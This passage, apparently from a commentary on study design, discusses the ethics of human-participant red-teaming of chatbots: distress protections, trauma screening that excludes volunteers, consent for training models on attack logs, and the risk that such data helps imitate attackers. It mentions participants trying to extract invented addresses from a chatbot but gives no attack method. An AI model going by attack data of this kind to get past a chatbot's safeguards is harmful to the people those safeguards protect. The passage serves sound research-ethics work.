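The study's human participants need protections. Kim and colleagues warned volunteers about offensive content when recruiting them, and screened them for symptoms of trauma. Participants could stop at any time with full pay, and researchers trained in counselling watched for signs of distress. Distress still rose significantly during the task, and the researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants. Trying to extract invented addresses from a chatbot should be much less upsetting, but participants can still receive unpleasant replies.

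These protections affect the data. Kim and colleagues rightly excluded seven volunteers because of the trauma screening, but people whom a stereotype has hurt badly may attack differently from those who remain. The researcher should report how many people the screening excluded from each group. Participants may also stop because they are upset or because they are bored, so the log should include a reason whenever a participant is willing to give one.

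Participants should know before they agree that the chatbot may refuse some messages whatever they write, and that the researcher will build a simulation from their answers and compare it with them. The consent form should ask separately about testing the chatbot and about training a model on their logs, because participants may agree to the first but not the second. A study of dock workers might produce the first good data on how they attack chatbots, and someone would need the same data to build a more convincing imitation of them.
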